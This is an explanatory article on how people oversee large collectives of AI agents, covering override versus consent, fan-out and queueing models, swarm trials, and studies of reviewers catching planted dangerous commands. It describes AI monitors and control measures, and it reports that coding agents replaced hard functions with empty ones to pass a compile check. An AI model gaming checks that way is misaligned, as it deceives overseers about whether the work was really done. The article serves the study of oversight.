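# Human oversight of large AI agent collectives: when to rely on cheap override and when to require informed consent

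## What does it mean to oversee a large collective of AI agents?

Human oversight of AI agents means watching what AI systems do on people's behalf and stepping in when something goes wrong. Overseeing a system that only answers questions mostly means reading each answer and deciding whether to use it. Agents also edit files, send messages, spend money and start other agents, often while nobody is looking, and one person may now be responsible for dozens or thousands of them. That person can let the agents proceed and step in where necessary, or make them wait for approval from someone who understands what is about to happen. Much of the practical difficulty is choosing which decisions should require approval.

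### Agents, orchestrators and collectives

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps, using tools that change things outside the conversation. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, the computer scientist Ian Foster (2026) distinguishes agents from ordinary software by writing that a process executes a program, while an agent pursues a goal.

A chain of dental clinics might use an ordinary stock program that reorders gloves whenever the count falls below 200 boxes. An auditor could read that rule before anyone switched the program on. An agent with the goal of keeping the clinics supplied with gloves works out its plan as it goes, so nobody can inspect the plan before launch. The agent may compare suppliers, split an order in two, or email a warehouse about a late delivery.

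Foster divides an agent into four parts, (G, Π, M, E). G is the goal, which may be incomplete and may change. Π is the policy generator, which chooses a course of action while the agent runs. M is memory that persists and affects later behaviour. E is the interface with the outside world, which consists of the actions the agent can take and the observations it can receive. The clinic company can write G and restrict E in advance. It can test Π but cannot list everything Π will produce, so someone has to keep supervising after launch.

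Suppose the company uses agents both to order supplies and to maintain its booking software. An orchestrator, which is an agent that divides a task and hands the parts to other agents, assigns the stock counts to one agent, the price comparison to another and the orders to a third. A second orchestrator hands out error reports to agents that write, test and install software fixes. Together they form an agent collective, which is a group of many agents that share tasks, resources or messages, whether or not one of them directs the rest. No single agent directs this collective, but the two groups affect each other because they use the same stock database. A software fix that changes how the database records a box of gloves can lead the ordering agents to buy ten times too many.

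The company's operations manager is the supervisor, the person responsible for what the agents do. If the company gives some of the monitoring to another AI, that system is an AI supervisor. When an agent or an AI supervisor passes a decision up to the manager, this is called an escalation. The manager also decides what the agents are allowed to do. An agent with access to the company's bank account has the capability to spend money, but as Foster points out, that access does not give it the authority to spend money on every goal. Authority comes from the person or organisation the agent acts for.

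### Before, during and after an action

A person can act on an agent's work before, during, or after it happens. If an agent orders gloves, for example, a manager can approve each order before it goes out, watch orders as they go out and stop a bad one, or read the ledger at the end of the month. These arrangements are usually called "human in the loop", "human on the loop", and audit or review.

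The names appear in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a summer 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. In her talk there, Anne Lauber-Rönsberg of TU Dresden listed approving an AI system's output (in the loop), monitoring the system while able to intervene (on the loop), and examining an output after somebody contests it. People may check every output or only a sample. She noted that the European Union's AI Act doesn't require everything on the list. Its rules for high-risk systems require oversight during use by a person who can intervene, for instance by stopping the system or overriding its output.

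The three-part timing was used earlier in work on autonomous weapons, where "before" means design, "during" means operation and "after" means review. These stages are easy to separate for a weapon, whose deployment is short, but an agent collective may run for months. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) therefore counts any review of past actions as "after", even if the system is still running. This means the timing applies to each action rather than to the system as a whole. At a given moment, the glove order may be complete, the anaesthetic order in progress and the order for X-ray film still waiting, so the manager's oversight comes after the first, during the second and before the third.

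Oversight can fail in different ways before, during and after an action. A person in the loop may do nothing except approve what a computer has already decided, which Manheim and Homewood describe as a veneer of oversight on an automated process. Watching during the action works only if the watcher understands the output and can intervene before harm occurs. A car's fuel injection runs too fast for that. Changes to a large body of software are hard to watch for a different reason: even its developers often do not understand what a change will affect. Manheim and Homewood conclude that tests or formal guarantees can provide the oversight that real-time watching cannot. An audit afterward helps only if the auditor's method can establish what happened.

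### Control and oversight

Manheim and Homewood reviewed how management research and AI policy use the words "control" and "oversight", and found that writers often conflate them. They propose separating the two and using "supervision" to cover both. Control is operational, takes place before or during operation, and aims to prevent failures. Oversight is either a matter of policy and governance or takes place after the fact, and it deals mostly with detection, remedy and incentives to improve.

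At the clinic company, a spending cap in the payment system is control, and the board's quarterly review of purchasing is oversight. An alarm that alerts the manager to an unusual order is also oversight. Manheim and Homewood call this kind of oversight passive because nobody has to watch continuously. The alarm can prevent harm only if somebody can put the order on hold, which is control. Manheim and Homewood argue more generally that all oversight meant to prevent harm depends on some control.

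The boundary between the two can shift with how a company describes its own system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a production line with a human quality inspector, which management can treat either as an automated system that the inspector oversees from outside or as a single system with a human in the loop. They think the description matters because it affects how people then manage the system.

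Langer and colleagues define human oversight more broadly, as a human activity of monitoring and intervening in AI-supported tasks, typically while the system runs, to reduce risk sufficiently. Stopping an order is therefore part of oversight under their definition but an act of control under the narrower one. The narrower definition is a useful test because designers who apply it must say what a safeguard can actually stop. But the AI Act also counts stopping and overriding as human oversight, and "oversight" without qualification has that wider sense.

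The seminar also settled on four requirements for an effective overseer, which are epistemic access, causal power, self-control and fitting intentions. The clinic company's manager must be able to find out what the agents are doing, be able to change it, be in a state to act on her own judgement, and intend to reduce the risk. She would lack causal power if she had a perfect dashboard but no authority to cancel orders, and she would lack fitting intentions if she had that authority but only wanted to clear the queue.

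### Override and informed consent

An override occurs when a person, without having been asked, stops, corrects or reverses something that agents are doing or have done. Informed consent is approval given before an action by someone who is entitled to give it, understands what will happen and can refuse.

| | Override | Informed consent |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts | The supervisor, unprompted | The agent or AI supervisor, by asking |
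| Does the action wait? | No | Yes, until the person answers |
| If the person does nothing | The action goes ahead, or stands | The action does not happen |

The bottom row matters most when the supervisor is busy. If the manager spends the afternoon in a meeting, an arrangement that relies on override lets every order through, including bad ones, whereas one that relies on consent holds up even the good orders, and a clinic may run out of anaesthetic. The row also shows that some arrangements are mislabelled. If the company sets requests to be approved automatically after an hour without a reply, it is relying on override, and the manager has an hour to object before each order goes through.

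Consent also differs from the approval prompts that companies commonly use to collect it. An approval prompt holds one action until a person says yes or no, but it does not ensure that the person reads the request. A manager who presses yes without reading has not given informed consent. People who answer many prompts tend to read them less carefully, a decline known as approval fatigue.

Standing consent is a middle option between asking every time and never asking. The manager approves a defined class of later actions once, with limits and an end date. For example, the manager might let the ordering agents buy from six named suppliers until the end of March, up to 500 euros an order. Within those limits, the agents do not wait for approval, and the manager again relies on override.

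### What an override costs

A company that relies on override needs to know how much effort each override takes. If an ordering agent buys 4,000 boxes of gloves for a clinic that needs 400, for example, people have to notice the mistake, decide what to do, act, repair the damage and answer for it.

The manager first has to notice one wrong line among the day's orders. Foster notes that a continuously operating agent acts between human observations, so by the time somebody sees a problem, the decisions behind it may be long past. The manager then has to find out whether the order is a mistake or a sensible bulk purchase ahead of a price rise. A second reviewer can help if the manager made a careless mistake, but according to Manheim and Homewood, further review does not help where reviewers lack the understanding to recognise that type of failure.

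Acting may mean cancelling the order with one click and then finding the other agent that is already renting storage space for the gloves. Repairing means paying the supplier's cancellation fee and correcting the stock forecast, which still counts boxes that will never arrive. Finally, somebody has to explain the episode to the finance department and perhaps to the supplier. Manheim and Homewood note that oversight for legal purposes sometimes requires a person who is accountable, not just present.

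An override is cheap if the total burden of noticing, deciding, acting, repairing and answering is small compared with the harm it prevents. A stop button makes only the acting easier. If a software agent has deleted patient records and no backup exists, a fast button does little good, because most of the burden is in the repair. Deciding, acting, repairing and answering arise only when an order looks wrong, but noticing requires the manager to check every order, since nobody can tell beforehand which ones deserve a look. Noticing is therefore the part that grows with the number of agents even if they make no more mistakes.

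### How large the collectives already are

The largest disclosed case comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In its September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company began publishing figures on its own use of agents and how well it oversees them. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. Ghaffary gives the figure as "over 30,000" in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

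Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the checks on these agents. An online monitor examines every action before it runs, usually within seconds. It blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion agent decisions from August that Anthropic analysed, or at least 21,000. A separate system scans the agents' transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review. About 50 of these reach a person each week.

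A billion decisions in a month is about 370 a second, and 50 cases a week is roughly one for every 4.5 million decisions. Beyond those 50 cases, staff also direct and supervise agents in their daily work. The figures come from Anthropic, which says it will bring in outside evaluators to monitor such numbers. Still, they suggest how the work is divided, with software examining everything and the monitoring system sending people a very small share.

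The other case involves a single engineer, Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs. In May 2026 he had agents translate its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner (2026) says in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that he used about 50 workflows in total over 11 days. In a typical workflow, one agent wrote code, two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. At some stages 64 agents worked at once. At the peak they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and in the busiest hour they saved 695 sets of changes, about one every five seconds.

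The agents wrote 1,300 lines of code a minute, too fast for anyone to read, so Sumner did not try to read it all. Before the main run, he spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. During the run, he read samples of the output and watched for trouble. Two minutes into the first full attempt, the agents were interfering with one another's unsaved work in the shared files, and he had the instructions changed for all of them. Later, some agents treated an instruction to make the code compile as permission to replace difficult functions with empty ones. He added a rule for the reviewing agents to reject these workarounds, and a few hours later the problem had stopped. Afterwards, he relied on a test suite with a million assertions, which Bun's developers already used to test the original code.

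Sumner's overrides were mostly corrections to the process, each of which changed the work of many agents. He could make them late without much harm because the agents were working on a separate copy of the code, so a bad hour wasted computing time but didn't affect users. The clinic company's software agents could work the same way, but its ordering agents could not, because an order leaves the company as soon as an agent places it. Sumner is also describing his own project, as an employee of Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He knew the original code better than almost any supervisor knows what their agents are working on, so his case is evidence of what one expert can supervise under good conditions.

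A supervisor's day stays the same length however many agents she oversees. If the clinic company has ten agents that each take a hundred actions a day, its manager can give each action almost 29 seconds in an eight-hour day. With a thousand such agents, each action gets less than a third of a second. The true load depends on how long an agent can work well alone and how long each problem takes to sort out, but at that size one person cannot review everything. Foster describes the change as a move from giving commands to allocating attention. Any action the manager does not review goes ahead because she earlier set a limit, gave standing consent, or judged that she could undo a bad result.

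## How does the work of oversight grow with the number of agents?

Two decades ago, robotics researchers tried to calculate fan-out, the number of robots one person can keep working effectively, from how long a robot can work alone and how long a person takes to help it. Their formulas apply only partly to AI agents.

### Activity time and interaction time

The computer scientists Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), proposed the simplest formula:

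fan-out = activity time / interaction time

Activity time is how long a robot makes useful progress after a command. Interaction time is how long a person needs to understand one robot's problem and deal with it. Suppose a command takes 2 minutes to work out and give, and keeps a robot working for 10. In an hour the person can give 30 commands, which produce 300 minutes of robot work. That keeps five robots working at any moment, which is the activity time divided by the interaction time (10 / 2). A sixth robot would only add idle time.

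The number of machines one person can look after depends on how much of the time each one needs attention. Nobody can drive two cars at once, because a car needs steering almost the whole time it moves, but one person can look after a great many factory robots, because each may run for months after a day of setup.

Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into four parts. Suppose one of the clinic company's ordering agents stops because a supplier has withdrawn a product. The manager looks over all the agents and picks the one that needs her (monitoring and selection). She then recalls what that agent was buying and for which clinic (context switching), decides what it should do instead (problem solving), and types the instruction (command expression). In the researchers' experience, giving the command takes a small part of the total time when there are many robots. They expected monitoring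 and context switching to take longer as a team grows, because the person has more robots to look over and more situations to recall. An interaction time measured with five agents therefore underestimates the time needed for each interaction with fifty.

To test the formula, the researchers had people steer simulated robots through mazes in search of ten targets. Eight people at a time raced for prizes. Each had 18 robots, more than the researchers thought anyone could use. They measured fan-out as the average number of robots in motion.

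| Simulated robot | Fan-out, 35% obstacles | Fan-out, 22% obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at the first obstacle | 1.46 | 1.84 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.94 | 3.36 |
| Plans a route around nearby obstacles | 5.11 | 9.09 |

More capable robots and easier mazes both raised fan-out. Dividing activity time by fan-out gave about the same interaction time for all three robots, as the formula predicts for robots with identical controls. A worse display lowered fan-out. When people had to scroll to see the whole maze, the planning robot's fan-out fell from 5.11 to 3.97. Higher speed also lowered fan-out, because a faster robot reaches its next obstacle sooner. When the simplest robots went three times as fast, their fan-out fell from 2.54 to 0.89, so people could not keep even one of them moving all the time.

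The simulated robots never crashed, and a moving robot was always getting closer to its goal, so Olsen and Wood could treat movement as progress. Activity is not a reliable sign of progress in software agents, because an ordering agent that is buying the wrong gloves would still count as active. Fan-out calculated this way is the number of agents a person can keep busy, whether or not the agents are doing the right thing.

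### Neglect time and waiting time

A second form of the formula uses neglect time, which is how long a robot can go without attention before its work falls below an acceptable level:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

The added 1 is the robot the person is currently dealing with. If each ordering agent can work alone for 30 minutes and the manager needs 5 minutes to sort out its problems, she has time for six others while it runs, so she can supervise seven. Olsen and Wood's version gives the same answer if the agent keeps working while she attends to it, because its activity time is then 35 minutes, and 35 / 5 = 7.

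Seven is a ceiling. The manager would have no spare minute in the 35-minute cycle, and each agent would have to need her just as she finished with the one before. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, a study of people supervising drones, therefore added the time that a vehicle spends waiting for a person:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

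If the manager's agents wait an average of 5 minutes before she starts on their problems, she can supervise only four of them, because 30 / (5 + 5) + 1 = 4.

A vehicle may wait because the person is busy with another one or has not noticed that it needs help. To measure both, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones. Participants had to replan when conditions changed, seven times in an easier half-hour session and 13 times in a harder one. Some worked from a table of times and others from a graphic timeline. A third group had a timeline that also warned of busy periods and suggested ways to relieve them. The last group used "management by exception", in which the computer carried out the steps at each target unless the person vetoed them within 30 seconds.

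The average recorded wait was 35 seconds when the participant was busy with another drone and 264 seconds when the participant had not noticed the problem. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones. Accounting for waiting time lowered the predicted fan-out in the harder sessions by 36% to 67%, depending on the display. Participants whose display suggested improvements struggled most, because they became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones.

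Even management by exception, which relies on override and spares the person most of the routine work, lost 36%. It does not help much when a plan needs changing and nobody has noticed. With only three people per display, the exact percentages mean little, and Cummings and Mitchell present their formula as an upper limit rather than a forecast. Still, people lost more time to problems they had missed than to problems in a queue, which matters for override because it depends on somebody noticing.

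Cummings and Mitchell also cite earlier studies in which performance declined significantly once people were busy more than 70% of the time. Under that limit, the manager could work for 24.5 minutes of each 35-minute cycle, which is enough for four agents but not quite five.

### What the supervisor believes about the agent

Neglect time depends on the person as well as the robot. Olsen and Wood first tried to measure it by putting a robot at a random place in a maze and timing how long it ran before it got stuck. The measured times were too long. Videotapes showed that people redirected robots before the robots ran into trouble, and gave them short trips because they did not trust the robots with long ones.

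*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) presents a new model of fan-out, the number of robots one person can operate at once. The model separates how long a robot can work by itself from how long the person thinks it can. The robot's ability sets the upper limit on fan-out, and the fan-out a person achieves falls further below that limit as the gap between belief and ability widens. In the paper's experiment, the two most common older models overestimated fan-out.

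Overestimating or underestimating how long agents can work unchecked reduces the number a manager can oversee. Suppose the clinic company's agents can work well for 30 minutes but the manager checks each one every 10. Her fan-out is then 10 / 5 + 1, or three, instead of seven. If she checks every hour instead, each agent's work is below standard for the last 30 minutes. Counting that half-hour as waiting time in Cummings and Mitchell's formula gives a fan-out of 30 / (5 + 30) + 1, which is less than two. Checking too rarely is also harder to notice than checking too often, because the manager doesn't feel overworked and the loss shows up only later, in the orders.

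### Why delays grow suddenly

The formulas treat waiting time as a fixed number, but it rises with the number of agents, slowly at first and then very fast. Sycara and Lewis, in *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, describe the person as the server in a queue and the robots that ask for help as the jobs. In the simplest mathematical model of such a queue, requests arrive at random, answers vary in length, and the person deals with one at a time. The average time from request to answer, in hours, is then

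1 / (answers per hour − requests per hour)

where "answers per hour" is the rate at which the person could work without a break. If the manager needs 2 minutes per answer, she can give 30 an hour.

| Requests per hour | Share of time she is busy | Average time from request to answer | Average number of open requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 3 minutes | 0.5 |
| 20 | 67% | 6 minutes | 2 |
| 27 | 90% | 20 minutes | 9 |
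| 29 | 97% | 60 minutes | 29 |

When requests rise by about a third, from 20 an hour to 27, the delay more than triples. Requests come in bunches, and the manager can clear a bunch only with the time she has to spare. She has time for ten more answers an hour at 20 requests but only three more at 27, so the next bunch arrives before she has dealt with the last. She also can't save idle minutes from a quiet morning for a busy afternoon.

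A manager who has coped well with ten agents has little warning that 14 will be too many, because waiting times rise sharply as she nears full capacity. If each agent asks for help twice an hour, the average wait is 6 minutes with ten agents, 15 minutes with 13 and half an hour with 14. With 15 agents, the requests match her full capacity, and the model no longer gives a stable average.

In real queues, unlike in this model, an agent that is waiting for an answer usually stops asking new questions, which keeps the queue from growing forever but leaves more and more agents idle. Sycara and Lewis also worked on a model in which the rate of new requests depends on how fast the person answers. They report that each robot's performance tends to decline smoothly as a team grows, with no sudden drop at the calculated fan-out. Fan-out is therefore a rough guide to where the trouble starts, and a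 team can already be doing worse well below it.

The order in which a person handles requests also matters. In one of their experiments on simulated search-and-rescue robots, an interface that showed only the oldest request led to worse results than one that listed every robot in difficulty. In a second experiment, where some faults took longer to repair than others, an interface that put the quickest repairs first did as well as the full list on several measures, and people using it overlooked fewer victims. For the clinic company, answering the quickest questions first would shorten the queue, but it could leave a slow and serious problem, such as a missing anaesthetic order, until last. Sycara and Lewis address this in later models by giving each robot its own penalty for waiting. A robot that has rolled over contributes nothing until someone rights it, while one that is searching the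 same area twice is still somewhat useful.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) list "oversight saturation" as a type of failure in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government. They warn that it can set in long before a mistake gets through, so the absence of accidents is poor evidence that reviewers are keeping up. They recommend setting a maximum review load per person for each risk level and time period, and tracking signs of strain such as the age of the oldest request and the time spent on each review. If the load exceeds the limit, the system has to slow down, pause its less important agents or bring in more reviewers. They also suggest letting automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions. The framework does not include an experiment showing where the maximum should be, so each company has to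 find its own. The queue calculation suggests setting it well below full capacity.

### Three patterns of growth

Sycara and Lewis argue that the work of oversight can grow with the number of agents in three ways, one of which is the pattern described so far, where each agent adds its own share of work. To describe these patterns, they borrow the notation computer scientists use for how the effort of a calculation grows with its size.

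In the constant pattern, written O(1), one command directs the whole group. A person who draws a search area on a map does the same work for five robots as for 500. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) describes a system in which a touchscreen gesture sets how a group of rovers should distribute itself, and each rover receives the same target. In software, Jarred Sumner's rule against empty functions was a command of this kind.

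Effort is proportional to the number of robots, O(n), when each robot needs individual attention but its problems do not affect the others. An example is identifying victims in pictures from search robots. The fan-out formulas and the queue both describe this pattern. One advantage is that a second supervisor can take over half the robots.

If robots depend on one another, the operator's effort grows faster than the number of robots, O(>n). Sycara and Lewis give the example of two robots pushing a box. When one pushes its corner, the box turns, so the operator has to move the other robot to straighten it, and then the first robot needs attention again. The clinic company has the same problem when the maintenance agent's software fix changes how the stock database counts gloves. The manager cannot judge the ordering agent's strange purchase without looking at the fix, and correcting one agent's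 work may disturb the other's.

The number of possible pairs of agents is a rough guide to how fast the work of oversight can grow. A group of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten agents form 45 pairs, 100 form 4,950 and 1,000 form 499,500. Most pairs never interact, so this is a count of where conflicts could occur, not of how much work the manager has. It also leaves out problems that involve three or more agents. Reid and colleagues point out, in discussing how to test such systems, that the number of possible states grows combinatorially with the number of agents. If each agent can be in just two states, ten agents have 1,024 combinations and 20 have more than a million.

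A company can reduce the number of pairs of agents that can interact by keeping agents apart. If it divides 100 agents into ten equal groups that share nothing, only 450 such pairs remain. The groups still have to combine their results eventually, and somebody has to check that the results fit together.

Sycara and Lewis note that robots under the constant pattern, which seems the obvious choice for a large collective, are hard to redirect because designers have fixed most of their behaviour in advance. In one experiment, 32 participants steered a simulated swarm that had to collect information from random places. They did worse than a program written for the task in open surroundings, but overtook it as obstacles and walls were added, provided they could select particular robots and give them new instructions. Human judgement was most useful when the situation was complicated, but using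 it meant giving up some of the simplicity of a single command.

The three patterns are a way of sorting tasks, and Sycara and Lewis describe their curves for each one as hypothesised. A team can also move between patterns during a single job, as happened in the largest field trial.

### One person and a hundred robots

From 2017 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran a programme called OFFSET to develop large groups of small drones and wheeled robots for use in cities. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports on the programme's last field exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, and concludes that one person can. On the main days of data collection, a single commander directed 81 to 93 real vehicles and 30 to 125 simulated ones. Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and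 voice, and a program used these to estimate workload every five seconds. Of the 12,181 estimates, 3.2% indicated overload.

The commander oversaw far more than four or seven robots, but did not supervise each of the hundred separately. The team had prepared mission plans and tested them in simulation. During the mission, the commander started each phase of the plan or chose a task such as surveying a building, and software picked nearby vehicles with the right equipment. Drones with low batteries flew home automatically. In engineers.scot's *swarm of more than 100 drones controlled by one person* (2024), Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes small adjustments, and says that no single person could drive each vehicle.

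Work of that kind is close to the constant pattern, but it became harder when the automation failed. During one shift the network kept dropping out, and the commander tried to give individual tasks while the team restarted the system. This caused the longest overload of the exercise, 4 minutes and 15 seconds. Another time, the team found that the software was assigning real and simulated drones to the same tasks. The commander had to pick out the simulated ones by hand, which turned a group command back into one decision per vehicle. The commander knew that a mistake could endanger the safety crew on the ground, and described feeling "red lined" when work like this was continual. A company that hires only enough supervisors for normal days will have too few on days like these, when it most needs someone to override.

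The 3.2% figure calls for some caution. Both commanders had helped develop the system and used it for several hours a week. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues used a model to estimate the visual load, although they expected vision to be a main part of the work. Their estimates cover how hard the commanders were working, not how many errors they missed. The commander also had help from other people, who watched for danger, changed batteries, ran the software that assigned vehicles and passed on instructions. Another OFFSET team, which describes its work in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), divided its people into five roles, including an engineer responsible for the swarm's health, and its commander did not command the vehicles directly. In Corvallis Advocate's *OSU Research*, Adams calls the result a first step and not "a final solution".

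### Developers and their coding agents

Software developers who run several coding agents at once are a closer comparison for most companies. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 experienced ones at a research organisation. They most commonly ran three agents at a time, and their usual maximums ranged from three to eight. One developer could hand out work to 20 agents in the cloud, but only for small, isolated problems. All 14 said coordinating and monitoring the agents took real effort. They forgot what they had told an agent to do, or came back to find it had been waiting for an answer. One had let agents do overlapping work in the same code and spent longer reconciling the results than it would have taken to do the tasks one at a time.

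Long and colleagues then built ParallelPilot, a tool to help with these problems. It identifies tasks that depend on each other or change the same file, keeps a summary of what each agent has done, and shows on one screen which agents need an answer. Sixteen other developers, most of them fairly new to running agents in parallel, used it for one set of six programming tasks and worked without it on another, with 20 minutes for each.

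| Average per developer | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Agents they would be comfortable supervising in future | 2.56 | 4.00 |

The rate of completed tasks rose by 63%, and the developers reported less effort in tracking agents and less switching between them. Their sense of control and their sense that they could redirect an agent successfully did not improve significantly. Olsen and Wood's four parts of interaction time help to explain this. The tool shortened monitoring and context switching, but judging whether an agent's code was right, and deciding what to do if it was not, remained as hard as before.

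The experiment cannot show whether a better screen would let someone supervise 20 agents. In each set, two tasks changed the same file and another two had to be done in order, so at most four could run at once without conflict. Developers with the tool were already close to that limit. Olsen and Wood saw the same effect in their mazes and called it task saturation, meaning that extra robots do not help when the job has no room for them. The participants also did not have to review or merge the finished code, which is a large part of supervision in ordinary work. The 63% gain is therefore in completing tasks, and it may shrink once someone has to check them.

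### What carries over from robots to agents

A supervisor of software agents faces the same limits of attention as a supervisor of robots. She deals with one difficult problem at a time while other agents wait, needs a moment to recall each agent's situation, and cannot help an agent whose trouble she has not seen. Software is easier to supervise in some respects. A company can give each agent its own copy of the files, whereas drones on the same street have to share it. Many software agents can also wait overnight for help, while the OFFSET drones had batteries that lasted 10 to 20 minutes.

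Requests from software agents are less likely to arrive independently, however. If a supplier changes its website, 50 ordering agents may ask for help in the same minute, far more than the simple queue model would predict. The manager can answer them all at once if the system groups them as one problem, but 50 separate approval prompts would take her 100 minutes.

A larger difference is how much agents leave for a person to review. A person can quickly check the location and battery level of a robot that has driven alone for an hour, but a software agent working alone for that long may have changed dozens of files that someone may need to read. Long and colleagues cite measurements in which coding agents produced 34 to 47 tokens a second (a token is a short piece of text, about three-quarters of a word), compared with roughly 5 for an adult reader. A person who read everything could not keep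 up with even one agent that wrote continuously.

This limits the benefit of longer neglect times. Suppose the manager needs 2 minutes to deal with an agent, plus 1 minute of checking for every 10 minutes it has worked alone. After 30 minutes of neglect time, the interaction takes 5 minutes and her fan-out is seven, as before. If a better agent can work alone for 300 minutes, the interaction takes 32 minutes and her fan-out rises only to about ten (300 / 32 + 1). It would be 61 if the interaction still took 5 minutes. However long the agents can work alone, she can never supervise more than 11 unless she checks their work faster.

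Automated tests can shorten the checking, and AI supervisors can take over part of it. The manager can also shorten it by reading less. All the formulas would then give a higher fan-out and a shorter queue, even if she had begun to let harmful actions through.

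## Do people who approve agents' actions catch the harmful ones?

The catch rate is the share of harmful actions put before a reviewer that the reviewer stops. It is a better measure of oversight than the length of the approval queue, which can be short even when the reviewer stops nothing harmful. The catch rate is hard to measure in ordinary work because nobody can count the harmful actions that went unnoticed. Experimenters can instead plant a harmful action and record who approves it.

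### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment of this kind. Claude Code, the company's agent for writing software, originally asked the user to approve each action. In auto mode, an AI supervisor checks the actions instead, allowing safe ones and blocking risky ones.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

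The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. The AI supervisor blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that it allowed. The remaining numbers follow from these:

| | AI supervisor blocked | AI supervisor allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
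| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both a tester and the AI supervisor, 943 of the harmful ones, or 89.6%, would have been stopped. That is about half a percentage point more than the AI supervisor would have stopped alone. The testers stopped only 5% of the harmful commands that the AI supervisor missed, where a backup was most needed, compared with about 15% of those it blocked. However, they were answering a full stream of prompts, and someone who sees only the few cases that an AI supervisor escalates might do better.

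Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the AI supervisor's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures compare different people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been clicking through them quickly from the start.

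*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) avoids that problem by following the same reviewers over time. It covers 11,429 reviews of AI agents' code by 400 repeat reviewers. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval rates for human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period. The typical agent submission did not get smaller, and approvals rose with each reviewer's experience rather than with the date. This is evidence against the explanation that the agents had simply improved. The study did not measure missed defects, so some reviewers may have correctly learned which work they could trust.

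### How far to trust the result

Anthropic was testing its own product shortly before making it the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. It also has a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions, since it reports in the same post that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more sets of code changes. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a commentary on the post, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that constant approval requests do not produce safe behaviour and that auto mode is better. But he notes that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through, and he asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims. No outside group appears to have repeated the experiment.

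The testers were not working on their own projects. A developer whose own customer database is at stake has more reason to read a prompt, so the study may underestimate how careful people are in real work. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous. Harmful actions in real work can look ordinary, which would make people miss more of them. The net effect of these differences is unknown, but it would have to be very large to reverse the result. If developers caught harmful commands three times as often on their own projects, they would catch 41%, still less than half of what the AI supervisor caught.

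The 89% figure is less certain than the ranking of the testers and the AI supervisor. A command swapped in from outside probably has little to do with the task, so software may recognise it more easily than a mistake that grows out of the task. Anthropic also does not report how many safe commands the testers or the AI supervisor blocked, which matters because a reviewer who blocked everything would have a perfect catch rate but be useless.

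### Approvals and harm in real sessions

Outside the experiment, Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. It takes this as a sign that many users click through by reflex, and notes that, by contrast, they reject 39% of proposed plans. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* gives an earlier figure of 93% for permission prompts.

An approval rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers catch harmful commands. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who refused all the dangerous ones and no others would approve 99.9%. Users who approve 97% would be refusing 30 times as many commands, perhaps because they want the work done differently. They could still be missing most of the dangerous ones, so the planted commands are better evidence.

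Many users' settings let agents act without asking for approval. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) run without an approval prompt. According to Anthropic, 5% allow any such command, and another 43% have rules broad enough to have nearly the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. These rules resemble standing consent but lack its limits and end date.

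Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 under manual approval and auto mode. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. An AI model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows of live data from a production database. Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those under manual approval contained harm of severity 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% under auto mode. The rate was also higher under manual approval at every other severity level the company tested.

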